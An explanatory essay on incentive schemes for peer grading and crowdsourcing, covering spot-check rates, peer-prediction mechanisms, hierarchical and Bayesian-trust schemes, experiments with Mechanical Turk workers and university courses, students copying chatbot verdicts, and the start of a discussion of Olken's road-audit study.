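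When three students grade an essay, all three write "good" about 31% of the time, and the assistant then reads the essay with probability 0.306. If at least one writes "bad", the assistant reads it with probability 0.389. On average, the assistant reads about 36% of the essays, or 109 out of 300, instead of the 150 needed when using the same probability for every essay.

When the graders disagree and the random number falls between 0.306 and 0.389, the assistant reads the essay but the teacher doesn't use the answer to check the students who wrote "good". This happens on about a fifth of the disputed essays that the assistant reads. Using the answer would take no more of the assistant's time, so ignoring it seems wasteful.

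But using it would change what students expect. A student who wrote "good" would then be checked at a rate of 0.389 whenever a classmate wrote "bad", giving the student more chances to win without reading. With both rates at 0.389, always writing "good" earns about 0.218R and reading only 0.204R, so students would stop reading. To restore the incentive to read, the teacher would have to check disputed essays more often.

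The teacher can save the assistant's time by committing to ignore some of the available answers. Zarkoob and colleagues proved that any scheme that uses every available answer on every grader takes more of that time, unless the two grades are equally common. In the example, the lowest possible rates for such a scheme are 0.306 if all three students write "good", 0.389 if two do, 0.437 if one does and 0.464 if none do. The assistant would have to read at least 117 essays instead of 109.

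They also proved that the teacher can't reduce the assistant's work by considering classmates' grades when she sets a student's checking rate, even though disagreement suggests that somebody made a mistake. Careful grading has to be a dominant strategy, so the scheme must work even if the classmates graded without reading.

The saving is larger when one grade is much more common than the other. In an example by Zarkoob and colleagues, 80% of the essays are good, graders are right 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the effort of reading. A uniform rate has the assistant read half of the essays. With separate rates and three graders per essay, the assistant reads 18%. With ten graders, this rises to 23%, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them wrote the grade with the higher rate. (The paper also gives a formula for the minimum saving, but it can't be right in general.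 In the running example it would promise a saving of 0.31, more than twice the actual saving, and it stays positive when the two grades are equally common, a case in which the paper itself shows that nothing is saved.)

These savings assume that a student who doesn't read writes the same grade on everything, or guesses at random. A feature that partly reveals quality changes the calculation. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a student who grades by length matches the assistant 60% of the time, and that he writes "good" as often as a careful reader does. He and the assistant then both say "good" on 36% of essays and both say "bad" on 24%, so reading improves his chance of a match by four percentage points for each grade. The condition for reading becomes

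0.04g + 0.04b ≥ 0.06,

so the two rates have to average at least 0.75, which is also the uniform rate needed in this case. With three graders per essay, separate rates would even increase the assistant's work, because the higher rate would apply to most essays. Lazy grades that have the same mix of "good" and "bad" as careful ones give the teacher no direction in which to aim her checks.

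## Using a few checks to make peer comparison reliable

With checks alone, the assistant's work grows in proportion to class size. Direct checking therefore suits classes of up to a few hundred students, according to *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015). For larger groups, several researchers have tried using a few trusted answers to make many comparisons between peers reliable.

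### A few reporters who always tell the truth

Jurca and Faltings (2005) made an early proposal for online ratings in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*. They kept Miller and colleagues' method of paying a customer for how well her report predicts another customer's, but with probability q the other report came from a trusted source instead. When q is 1, honesty is the only equilibrium. Trusted reports are expensive, so they asked how low q could be.

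In Jurca and Faltings's example, a web service has a 40% chance of being good. A good service satisfies 90% of its customers and a bad one 15%. If everyone is honest, a satisfied customer expects a payment of 0.79, but if everyone always reports satisfaction, each earns 0.95. To eliminate universal praise as an equilibrium, the organiser has to make honesty pay more for a dissatisfied customer even when everyone else reports satisfaction, which takes a q of about 0.65. A q of about 0.41 is enough to make universal praise pay less than honesty on average. Jurca and Faltings argued that making honesty pay best would be enough in practice, because they expected rational people to choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

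Dasgupta and Ghosh seemed to need far fewer trusted reports. Suppose each essay has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted grader, who always reports honestly and is right more than half the time. Under corrected agreement, careful and honest grading by everyone is then "essentially the only equilibrium". The teacher doesn't have to know who the trusted graders are.

The correction makes a small minority of trusted graders effective. It removes the reward for joining in when everyone else writes "good", so a student can earn something only by being compared with a trusted grader, and only if she reads. If trusted graders make up a share t of the class, reading earns her 0.1728tR on average.

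This reward still has to cover her effort of 0.06R, which requires t to be at least 0.347, the same as the checking rate for corrected checks alone. If only 5% of graders are trusted, R has to be about seven times as large. Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, likewise note that a small fraction of honest workers is enough only if the organiser scales up the rewards. Because the trusted graders are a share of the class, their number grows with class size.

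At least one other equilibrium can persist despite a small trusted minority. If everyone else reads the essays and reports the opposite of what they conclude, a student does best to do the same, because the teacher will usually compare her with one of them. Such behavior would be strange for a class, and a handful of checks would expose it.

A signal that students can share without reading the essays, such as length, is a more serious problem. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that a student who makes no effort can do no better than toss a coin. But if half the essays are long and everyone else grades by length, more than 74% of the graders must be trusted for her to gain by reading, however large R is.

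De Alfaro and colleagues thought it implausible that students would coordinate on a feature unrelated to quality, because they would have to agree on a rule that gave some of their own essays low grades for no good reason, and the students who lost out would object. This is a fair reason not to worry about elaborate schemes, such as grading by the number of letters in the title, but students can all grade by length without agreeing on anything.

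### Checking only the top layer

The hierarchy that de Alfaro and colleagues proposed needs only a fixed number of checks, however large the class becomes. Suppose that each student grades five essays:

1. The teacher gives each student in the bottom layer five essays.
2. She places these students in groups of five, with one student from the next layer above each group. That student also grades five essays, one chosen at random from each member of the group.
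3. She adds layers in the same way until only five students remain at the top. The assistant then reads one essay from each of them.
4. Each student loses credit if her grade for the shared essay differs from the grade given by the person above her.

Students don't know which of their essays the person above them will also grade, and everyone does the same kind of work. With four layers, the numbers are:

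| Layer | Students | Essays they grade | Essays shared with the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 25 | 5, with the assistant |
| Second | 25 | 125 | 25 |
| Third | 125 | 625 | 125 |
| Bottom | 625 | 3,125 | 625 |
| Total | 780 | 3,900 | 780 |

With 780 graders, the assistant reads five essays. A fifth layer would add 3,125 graders without giving the assistant more work. In this basic version, 2,500 of the 3,125 essays have only one grader. A class of 780 students would submit only 780 essays, so each essay would need five graders. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, showed that such a hierarchy is easy to build if the organiser decides who grades what. If she can't, finding the best hierarchy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large class.

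In the running example, reading an essay raises a student's chance of matching a careful grader by 0.12, and each essay has a one-in-five chance of being the shared one. If she loses S for a mismatch, she should read when 0.12S/5 ≥ 0.06R, so S must be at least 2.5R. The same penalty works in every layer because a careful student is as accurate as the assistant. With 2.5R at stake on each check, using checks alone would require the assistant to read 156 of the 780 essays (a rate of 0.20) instead of five.

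De Alfaro and colleagues also proved a more general result, in which workers choose how accurate to be. Let k be the number of tasks each worker does, f(e) the effort of keeping her error rate on a task down to e, and C the penalty for a mismatch. To keep everyone's error rate below ε, the organiser needs

C ≥ k|f′(ε)| / (1 − 2ε).

The numerator measures how much effort a worker saves, over all her tasks, by letting her error rate rise slightly. The denominator accounts for her superior's mistakes. If her superior errs 20% of the time, the penalty must be five-thirds as large as it would be if her superior never erred. The condition doesn't depend on the number of layers, so the incentive is as strong in the lowest layer as in the highest. Workers can differ in ability, as long as their average ability is high enough.

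The guarantee that careful grading is the only equilibrium depends on students knowing their own layer. The assistant checks only five of the 780 students, so a student who doesn't know her layer has a 1 in 156 chance of being checked. If everyone else writes "good", she does best to write it too. But if the five students at the top know they are there, they have a reason to read the work they grade, no matter what their classmates do. The 25 below them can work this out, so they have a reason to read too, and the same reasoning applies to each layer down to the bottom. Students don't need to know who is above or below them, and not knowing makes it harder to collude.

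This reasoning becomes more fragile further down, because students have to trust everyone above them to follow it. Suppose a student thinks the person above her either reads carefully or writes "good" on everything. Reading raises her chance of a match by 0.12 if that person reads and lowers it by 0.44 if not. No penalty will persuade her to read unless she thinks there is at least a 79% chance that the person above her does. A careless student in the top layer could therefore undermine the incentives of the 155 students below her, a fifth of the class. De Alfaro and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme isn't fair to every individual, since a student's reward depends on how the students above her behave.

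### Testing graders on one another's answers

Goel and Faltings wanted a scheme in which a worker's reward didn't depend on how careful or accurate her peers were. Under Deep Bayesian Trust, an organiser tests a few workers on known answers and then uses their other answers to test more workers:

1. She gives each of the first workers a batch that mixes gold questions with fresh tasks.
2. She estimates each worker's accuracy from the gold questions and pays her accordingly.
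3. She gives a worker's fresh tasks to several new workers, together with some more fresh tasks. From how often a new worker agrees with the earlier one, she calculates the new worker's accuracy, allowing for the earlier worker's known error rate.
4. She repeats the process with the new workers' answers until she has enough answers to every task.

Suppose the earlier worker is right 80% of the time, like the careful students in the running example. When she calls an essay good, it really is good with probability 0.857. When she calls it bad, it is nevertheless good with probability 0.273. Let a be the chance that a new worker says "good" about a good essay, and b the chance that he says "good" about a bad one. The organiser can see how often he says "good" in each group:

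- 0.857a + 0.143b of the essays that the earlier worker called good
- 0.273a + 0.727b of the essays that she called bad

If the two frequencies are 0.714 and 0.364, the solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The two workers agree on only 68% of the essays, but the organiser can tell that the new worker is right on 80%.

She pays him β(a − b), where β is a fixed amount. He earns 0.6β on average for careful and honest work, nothing for writing "good" on everything, and −0.6β for reporting the opposite of what he thinks. If the earlier worker had been less accurate, the two would have agreed less often, but the equations correct for this, so his expected payment would have been the same. The organiser can even compare him with someone who always reports the opposite verdict, but leaves out anyone who always writes "good", because those answers don't separate good essays from bad ones.

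Goel and Faltings proved that if β is large enough to compensate workers for their effort, careful and honest work is a worker's best strategy whatever the others do. Unlike the reward in ordinary spot checks, β doesn't have to rise as gold questions become rarer. In their simulation, 30 gold questions given to five workers supported 780 workers in four rounds of 5, 25, 125 and 625. Each simulated worker was equally likely to be honest, to ignore the tasks or to reverse every answer, and the honest ones earned the most on average.

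The proof compares only strategies that a worker applies to every task in a batch, so it doesn't cover a worker who recognises the tasks that determine her pay and takes care only over those. Workers could identify these tasks by comparing their batches, because five people share the same 30 test questions while their other tasks differ. De Alfaro and colleagues raised this objection to gold questions in general, imagining students who ask each other whether they also had to grade the app with the ball that goes through the green wall.

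The proof also assumes that two workers' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Suppose longer essays tend to be better, so that a student who grades by length matches the assistant 60% of the time. This student would score about 0.32 on gold questions with perfect answers, compared with 0.60 for a careful reader. But if the student is instead compared with another who grades by length, the two agree on everything, and the equations give a score of about 3.2. The organiser would notice something was wrong because the highest possible score is 1. A weaker shared habit could raise scores without pushing them above 1.

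Finally, the theorem assumes a very large number of shared tasks. With 30 tasks, a careful worker's score has a standard deviation of about 0.15 when the organiser uses gold questions, and about 0.30 when she uses the answers of an earlier worker who is right 80% of the time. Her uncertainty about that earlier worker's accuracy adds error. The payments are fair on average, but noisier for workers in later rounds.

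### Why adding peer rewards can still require more checks

De Alfaro and colleagues also analysed a scheme without layers, which illustrates Gao and colleagues' finding that hybrids need more checks. The teacher compares the grade a student gives an essay with her own if she has read it, and otherwise with the average of the other students' grades. In one example, where a review takes five minutes and the teacher wants to rule out grades that are a full point off on a ten-point scale, she has to check half of the essays. If she instead gave a constant reward for unchecked grades, she would have to check a quarter.

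Even at the higher rate, a student who reads the essay doesn't do best by reporting its true grade straight away. If an essay deserves 6 and everyone else gives it 10, her best report is 8. If the others respond the same way, the grade falls to 7, then 6.5, and so on towards 6. With checks alone, her best report would be 6 from the start.

Gao and colleagues' theorem covers schemes like this one, in which every student is equally likely to be checked and the teacher may compare an unchecked student with classmates who have read nothing. The hierarchy avoids this problem by giving the person above a reason to read before anyone relies on her grade. But the hierarchy guarantees careful grading only in equilibrium, whereas checks alone can make careful grading a dominant strategy. Deep Bayesian Trust achieves a form of dominance by correcting for each peer's accuracy, but only if workers treat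 all tasks alike and make independent errors.

### Letting disagreement decide where to check

Peer reports can also be useful without affecting anyone's reward. The teacher can base students' rewards only on random checks and use disagreements between graders to decide which other essays the assistant should read.

If three careful students grade each essay in the running example, they disagree on 48% of the essays. The majority is wrong on 20% of these, but on only 1.5% of the essays where all three agree. An assistant who was always right could therefore find 92% of the majority's mistakes by reading every disputed essay. Reading the same number of essays at random would find only 48% of them. (An assistant who errs on one essay in five would add little, because a two-to-one majority is already right 80% of the time.)

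This method fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose 30 of the 300 essays are bad but sound so authoritative that every student calls them good. No dispute arises, so the assistant never reads them, whereas random checks at a rate of 0.50 would reach about 15. A class that writes "good" on everything also produces no disputes. Agreement should sometimes arouse suspicion, and Zarkoob and colleagues give the example of a very difficult problem set on which the graders all award high marks. To notice this, the teacher needs to know beforehand how difficult the problems are.

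Gao and colleagues suggested that basing checking rates on students' reports might help detect and punish uninformative equilibria. Zarkoob and colleagues warned that such rates could also create new ways to manipulate the scheme. For example, suppose each student receives R unless she fails a check, and the teacher checks every disputed essay. If the rest of the class writes "good" on everything, an honest reader causes a dispute each time she writes "bad", and she fails the resulting check on 16% of all essays. To make reading worthwhile for her, the teacher would also have to check 79% of the undisputed essays, whereas under a uniform rate it would be enough to check 50% of all essays.

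If students earned R only by passing a check, they would instead have an incentive to provoke disputes. A student could do this by writing "bad" on every essay, which would earn more than reading them if the teacher checked fewer than 55% of the undisputed essays. The teacher can avoid both problems by basing rewards only on the randomly chosen checks and using the extra readings only to correct the essays' grades.

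## Experiments with crowd workers and students

The calculations so far assume that graders work out which behaviour earns the largest reward and then follow it. Real people may misread the rules, or stay honest when lying would earn them more. Researchers have studied how people behave on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a job marketplace, and in university courses.

### Matching a colleague or matching an expert

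Few experiments have compared the two kinds of reward on the same task. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) describes one from 2013, in which Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for agreeing with one randomly chosen worker raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching the correct answers.

Money alone doesn't easily explain this. A colleague may have miscounted, so the correct answer is the more reliable target, and a worker who cared only about pay should have tried at least as hard to match it. Perhaps workers took more care because they pictured another person going through the same list. In an earlier study, Shaw, Horton and Chen tested many payment schemes on workers who classified a website's content, and also found that rewards based on agreement did best. They suggested that people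 judge more objectively when they have to think about what others will answer.

Harris asked workers to rate, from one to five, how well job applications fitted a job description. He paid them bonuses for agreeing with an experienced recruiter or penalised them for disagreeing. The incentives improved accuracy significantly, and bonuses worked better than penalties.

According to Faltings and colleagues, the possible answers in the two studies that favoured rewarding agreement were about equally likely, so workers couldn't improve their chance of a match by guessing the most common one. Players could do so in the ESP game, however, which gave two players points for attaching the same label to an image. Very common labels were the easiest to match, so the designers had to declare them taboo and award no points for them.

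### A game in which honesty takes no effort

In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues reported in *Trick or Treat* what they described as the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction scheme. They wanted to know which equilibrium people would choose when a scheme has several. Alice Gao, who led the experiment, also led the later theoretical work on spot checks.

In each game, three or four Mechanical Turk workers played 20 or 30 rounds as children collecting sweets at Halloween. Each round, the computer chose one of two types of house with equal probability. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time; otherwise, both gave gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, and paid each player by comparing her claim with the others'. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary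 of everyone's claims in earlier rounds.

Workers received $1 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. They had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing. 1,988 people played 861 games. The analysis excludes 37 of these games because a player lost their connection. For comparison, one group played alone and received a fixed $0.90 per round whatever they claimed.

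The table gives average rewards in dollars.

| Payment rule | If everyone is honest | If everyone makes the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, with M&M's paying more | 0.91 | 1.50 for M&M's, 1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Match one other player, with both sweets paying the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
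| Four players, with unanimity unstable | 0.90 | 0.80 | No game reached the honest equilibrium |
| Four players, with unanimity paying badly | 0.50 | 0.15 | No game reached the honest equilibrium |
| Fixed payment | 0.90 | 0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first rule, everyone claimed M&M's at the start in only about 8% of games. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to that claim later. At most about 5% of games under either of the first two rules ended in the honest equilibrium.

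The second rule paid the same for both claims, which made it less obvious which one to choose, and more players began honestly (32%, compared with 16%). But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and several players wrote afterwards that they had deliberately settled on gummy bears for this reason.

The two rules for four players used a remedy that Jurca and Faltings had proposed in 2009. An organiser can make unanimity unprofitable by comparing each claim with all three of the others. This stopped most groups from settling on a single claim, but it didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players claimed one sweet or the other almost at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated to work out. Under the fourth, about a quarter of the players had settled on always claiming M&M's by the end, although fewer than 2% of games became unanimous.

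The shares of games make the peer schemes look somewhat worse than they were, because one dishonest player is enough to keep a group from an honest equilibrium. Even if two-thirds of players were honest, only about 20% of randomly formed groups of four would have four honest players. The shares of individual players are easier to compare. Between 15% and 20% were honest for the whole game under the first, third and fourth rules, compared with 67% under the fixed payment.

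That is still a large gap, but the fixed payment may not explain all of it. Those workers also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they had no example of dishonesty to copy. The instructions also made clear to everyone that claiming the wrong sweet was acceptable.

More importantly for grading, players received their signal without any effort. Telling the truth was easiest, and Gao and colleagues suspected that this was why players on fixed pay were honest. They concluded that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour, and may suit tasks where honesty takes much more. A teacher who uses only spot checks also gives a fixed reward for each unchecked report. The experiment suggests that this needn't tempt students to misreport a view they have already formed, but it doesn't show whether they would read the essay.

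The experimenters knew of only one earlier study that set out to evaluate the incentives of a peer scheme. In 2012, John and others surveyed psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices and used Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honesty. Psychologists offered this incentive admitted to more such practices than a control group did. Because the subject is embarrassing, more admissions probably mean more honesty, although nobody could verify the answers.

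### Counting cameras in a crowd

Faltings and colleagues objected that the Halloween experiment was a game played repeatedly, unlike normal crowd work. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones visible in a photograph of a crowd, a tedious task with a correct answer of 34. To create a misleading shared cue, they told some workers that such images contained 60 devices on average. They told others that the average was 34, and gave the rest no number.

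Most of the payment schemes promised about five cents on average. Under plain matching, a worker received one cent, plus four more if her count came within one of another worker's. Under a simplified Peer Truth Serum, the bonus for a match was one cent if the matching count was close to the number in the instructions and six cents otherwise. About 100 workers did the task under each condition. The table shows how far their average count was from 34.

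| Payment | No number given | Told 60 | Told 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cents, no bonus | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| One cent, no bonus | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Bonus for "a reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | – | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

Among workers who were told 60, the Peer Truth Serum reduced the error by 86% compared with a flat five-cent payment, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). Its advantage over plain matching was less certain (p = 0.06). When workers were told the correct number, none of the bonuses improved significantly on the flat payment.

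Faltings and colleagues also paid some workers a flat one cent, because the advertised five cents might have attracted different workers from the one cent advertised with a bonus. They concluded that the flat one cent made no important difference. But workers who received it came closer to the truth than those with a bonus for matching, both when given no number and when given the misleading one. Plain matching therefore shows no benefit in those two cases when compared with workers who saw the same advertised pay. The Peer Truth Serum still reduces error on that comparison, but by 72% rather than 86%.

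The experimenters ran each condition in separate batches instead of assigning workers at random, so part of any difference may reflect which workers were online. The error is also for the average count, which can be nearly right even when some workers' counts are much too high and others' are much too low.

The Peer Truth Serum had another advantage in this experiment because the experimenters had planted the wrong answer, 60, and so knew it would attract workers. An ordinary company wouldn't know this. The experimenters then offered six times as much for matching a peer on a different answer, and some workers may have taken this as a hint that 60 was wrong.

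The Bayesian Truth Serum did worst. It used wording from the study by Shaw and colleagues, in which thinking about other people's answers had seemed to help. Here the wording confused people, and 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes. A scheme may lose its theoretical advantages if workers can't follow its rules.

### Why the results differ

The Halloween players often stopped reporting honestly, whereas the workers who counted cameras became more accurate under at least one peer scheme. Several differences between the experiments could account for this. The Halloween players chose between two possible claims, could earn a bonus of up to $1.50, and kept the same partners for 20 or more rounds. The camera counters did a single task for a few cents, could answer with any number, and never saw anyone else's answer.

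None of the experiments varied these features one at a time, so they don't show which mattered most. Seeing earlier claims probably helped, because it let players signal to each other without speaking. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because a third of the players under the first Halloween rule claimed M&M's from the first round, before they had seen anyone else's claims. They presumably did so because the payment table showed that this paid best.

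The camera experiment also gives some idea of how readily workers adopt a shared cue. If everyone told 60 had answered 60, the average would have been off by 26. Under plain matching it was off by 3.34, so if those who didn't copy the number were right on average, at most about 13% copied it. In theory, a whole class could settle on such a cue, but these workers mostly counted, even though the instructions gave them an obvious number to agree on.

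Peer grading has features of both experiments. Reading takes effort, as counting does, but students have even more opportunity to coordinate than the Halloween players had, because they grade every week for a term, see their marks and can talk freely. Archives of real grades are only a partial substitute for experiments on peer grading. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, applied several peer schemes to three million assessments from the online course platform edX, but those students had not graded under the schemes, so the data don't show how they would have responded to the payments.

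### A course built on spot checks

The longest record of spot checks in a classroom comes from the University of British Columbia, where Wright and Leyton-Brown used them before publishing the theory with Gao. In *Mechanical TA*, Wright and Thornton describe the software and its first three years, from 2011 to 2013, in a fourth-year course on computers and society. The roughly 70 students each wrote 11 short weekly essays and three more in exams. The course could not have assigned that much writing if teaching assistants had had to grade all of it.

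In the 2013 version, three students reviewed each essay without knowing who wrote it. They scored it from zero to five on argument, subject, evidence and English, and justified each score in writing. The essay's grade was the median of the three totals. Students belonged to one of two groups, and reviewed only essays by others in their own group:

- Everyone began as a supervised reviewer. An assistant read every essay that supervised students reviewed, set its grade and marked the reviews.
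- Students became independent once their reviews were good enough. Their grades then counted, and they received full credit for every review unless an assistant checked it and found fault.

Keeping supervised reviewers separate from the others saves the assistants work. If the groups were mixed, any essay with even one supervised reviewer would go to an assistant, and assistants might have to read most of the essays.

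Assistants checked a random selection of the independent students' essays and every essay that received 80% or more. The second rule removes the easiest shortcut, since a group that gives high marks to everything is certain to be checked. It has less effect on a lone reviewer who always gives high marks, because the median may stay below 80%. If an assistant found a poor review, she could also mark the student's earlier reviews, and the student could return to the supervised group. A student could therefore lose much more from a single failed check than the credit for one review, so a lower checking rate is enough, as in Becker's argument.

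Students could also appeal a grade if they explained their reasons in at least 100 words. Appeals discourage unfairly low marks, just as the 80% rule discourages unfairly high ones. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024) point out in *Mechanical TA 2* that neither deters students from giving everything a middling grade, so the random checks have to do that.

In 2013 the course added calibration essays, gold questions used openly for practice. Four assistants each graded 27 essays from an earlier year and kept those on which they could agree. A student who reviewed one of these essays immediately saw the correct grades next to her own. If her grades were close to the correct ones often enough, she would become independent before an assistant had marked any of her reviews.

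The results over the three years are encouraging but hard to interpret:

- In 2011, the standard for becoming independent was low, and checks and appeals later sent many students back. In 2013, nearly a third of the class became independent after one assignment and everyone did by the end, with only one student sent back along the way. However, nobody qualified before the first assignment, so the assistants still had to grade all of those essays.
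- Independent students wrote better reviews than supervised ones, and the 95% intervals for the two averages did not overlap.
- Midterm and final exam marks were clearly higher in 2013 than in either earlier year (p < 0.001).

The gap in quality between the groups shows that the sorting worked, because students who had reviewed well continued to do so. It doesn't show that the threat of a check made them careful, because every student faced that threat. Calibration may have caused the rise in exam marks, but there are other possible causes. The teachers introduced a much more detailed marking guide in 2013, from which students could learn what a good essay looks like, and each year had different students.

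Wright and Thornton also measured the benefit of practice. A student's distance from the correct grade fell by an average of 0.085 points with each calibration essay. They describe this as an improvement of about 4%, but 0.085 is about 0.4% of the 20-point scale. Some of the trend may arise because they lined up the data by the date each student became independent. Students could earn that status by grading calibration essays accurately, so their last few grades before that date would tend to be accurate even if nobody had learned anything.

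The teachers could have tested whether the checks improved grading by assigning students at random to different checking rates and having assistants mark the same number of reviews from each group. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the students were careful because of the checks, because they had practised, or because most of them would have been careful anyway.

### Larger classes and a hybrid

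The same course later moved to a new version of the software. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown report on four offerings, the last in autumn 2022. Each had 118 to 194 students and 11 assignments. Four or five students usually graded each essay, and three to five assistants checked 474 to 934 essays per offering. If the smallest class had the fewest checks and the largest class had the most, the assistants checked roughly 37% to 44% of the essays.

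The system saved the assistants a good deal of reading but still relied on them heavily. They concentrated on essays with suspiciously high grades, essays on which the graders disagreed widely, and essays graded by supervised students, so most of their checks were not random.

In the last two offerings, the software also estimated each student's dependability from the grades that students and assistants gave. The estimate combines the probability that the student makes an effort with a measure of how close her grades come to the true ones when she does. A student gets a low score if she gives every essay the class average or if her grades are erratic. Teachers can use the score to decide who needs supervision, how much weight each grade carries, and how much credit a student earns for grading.

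When a teacher awards credit this way, a student's credit depends partly on whether she agrees with her classmates, so the scheme no longer relies on checks alone. If all the students graded by length, the software could wrongly rate them as careful because they agreed, unless enough of the assistants' grades contradicted theirs.

Measured dependability rose during each term, by as much as 36% in 2022. Some of that rise likely comes from the software, which starts every student with a low estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. A careful student's estimate would therefore rise over the term even if her grading never changed.

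In three of the four offerings, the most dependable fifth of graders received better marks for their own essays than the least dependable fifth. This may only mean that strong students both write and grade well. Students' average rating of the fairness of their grades rose from 2.7 out of 5 in the first two offerings to 3.25 in the last two, after the new estimates were introduced. Appeals fell from about one per student to 0.57, but mostly in the second offering, before the software estimated dependability. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown attribute much of the fall to a new button that let students report a bad review without appealing against the grade.

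These figures suggest that a demanding course can use this system without losing students' trust. But no comparable class ran without the checks or without the estimates, so we can't separate the effect of either from the effects of new students, more practice and better software.

### When workers recognise the gold questions

Companies rarely have an assistant read Mechanical Turk workers' work afterwards, and more often rely on gold questions. According to Faltings and colleagues, these are good at filtering out workers who always take shortcuts, but not those who do so only some of the time. Workers who recognise the gold questions can also take care over only those, a problem that Deep Bayesian Trust shares.

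Workers can easily recognize gold questions if a company reuses them. Suppose 1,000 workers each receive 50 tasks, five of them from a pool of 20 gold questions, and each ordinary task goes to three workers. Two workers who compare their batches will share 1.25 gold questions on average but only about 0.09 ordinary tasks, so a task they share has about a 93% chance of being gold. If ten workers pool their lists and note every task that appears at least twice, they will find about 15 of the 20 gold questions and about four ordinary tasks.

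At first, one task in ten was gold. For a worker who recognises those 15 questions, only about 2.7% of the remaining tasks are gold, so the stake on each remaining gold task would have to be 3.7 times as large to keep her careful. The company could write new gold questions for every batch, but then it would lose the savings from reusing old ones. It could also choose which ordinary answers to check after the work is done, as the assistants did in Mechanical TA, so that workers can't recognise the checks in advance.

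Gold questions can be openly marked if their purpose is to teach. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, studied workers who marked faces in photographs. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of faces rose, up to 14 in one image. The researchers blamed inconsistent experience, mental load and badly designed pay, and tried visible gold questions alongside financial incentives and changes to the workflow. Visible gold can teach workers how much care a difficult image needs, but it can't be used to check their effort on other images.

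### Copying from a chatbot

An annotator can now also avoid the work by pasting a question into a chatbot. If many annotators use the same one, its answer becomes a shared signal that takes little effort to get. Unlike an essay's length, the chatbot's answer may be quite accurate, so it can pass checks that would catch a cruder shortcut.

In the running example, suppose that a chatbot correctly judges 70% of good essays and 70% of bad ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of human readers. Students who paste its verdicts always agree with each other, so corrected agreement pays each of them about 0.50R for almost no effort, while careful readers keep 0.113R. If the teacher relies on checks alone, the pasted verdicts match the assistant's 62% of the time. As with grading by length, checks can deter a shortcut this accurate at the current stake only if she checks every report.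 Deterring a more accurate shortcut would require a higher stake.

Even if the chatbot is right 80% of the time, as careful students are, the teacher benefits from having several students read for themselves. The majority of three careful readers is right about 90% of the time, whereas three copies of the chatbot's verdict are right 80% of the time. The copies also never disagree, so she gets no warning when the verdict is wrong.

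The teacher can ask the chatbot for its verdict herself, so she knows something about this shortcut that she may not know about others. This lets her use Kong and Schoenebeck's idea of comparing only essays that look alike at a glance. She sorts the essays by the chatbot's verdict and applies corrected agreement within each group, so students who paste the verdict earn nothing. With the 70% chatbot, careful readers still earn about 0.146R on average before subtracting their effort, because essays with the same verdict still vary considerably in quality.

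The correction is sensitive to which chatbot the students use. If theirs gives a different verdict from the teacher's on one essay in ten within each group, students who paste its verdicts still agree with each other on every essay, but their verdicts on different essays in the same group match only 82% of the time. Pasting then pays 0.18R, which is more than careful readers earn even before subtracting their effort. A different model or a differently worded question could be enough to produce this gap.

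The teacher can also choose gold questions that the chatbot often gets wrong. If the answers are known perfectly and the questions are drawn at random, a careful student is right on 80% of them and the chatbot on 70%, so the teacher needs a checking rate of 0.60. If she instead chooses questions so that the chatbot is wrong on half of the good essays and half of the bad ones, a student who pastes its verdict, reverses it or always writes "good" is right half of the time. Careful students are still right on 80%, provided that the essays that mislead the chatbot are no harder for people, so the required rate falls to 0.20.

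Such questions take the expert longer to prepare. If the chatbot errs on 30% of essays, she has to read about five to find three suitable questions. If it errs on 5%, she has to read about 20 to find one mistake.

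## What audits of taxpayers, builders and inspectors show

The courses that used spot checks never varied the checking rate at random. Economists have randomized it outside the classroom, among people with more to gain from a false report: villagers who build roads with public money, taxpayers, and inspectors whose clients pay them.

### Promising an audit to road builders

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national development programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than the village government normally spent in a year. An elected team of villagers bought the sand, rocks and gravel and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived, or for days of work that neighbours had given for free.

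A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken picked subdistricts at random, and the 283 villages in them were told, after receiving their budgets but before starting to build, that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would go through the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at a public meeting.

Olken measured theft using a separate team of engineers, not the auditors' findings. The engineers dug ten holes in each road to see how much material it contained, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel goes missing when nobody steals any. Missing spending is the gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost.

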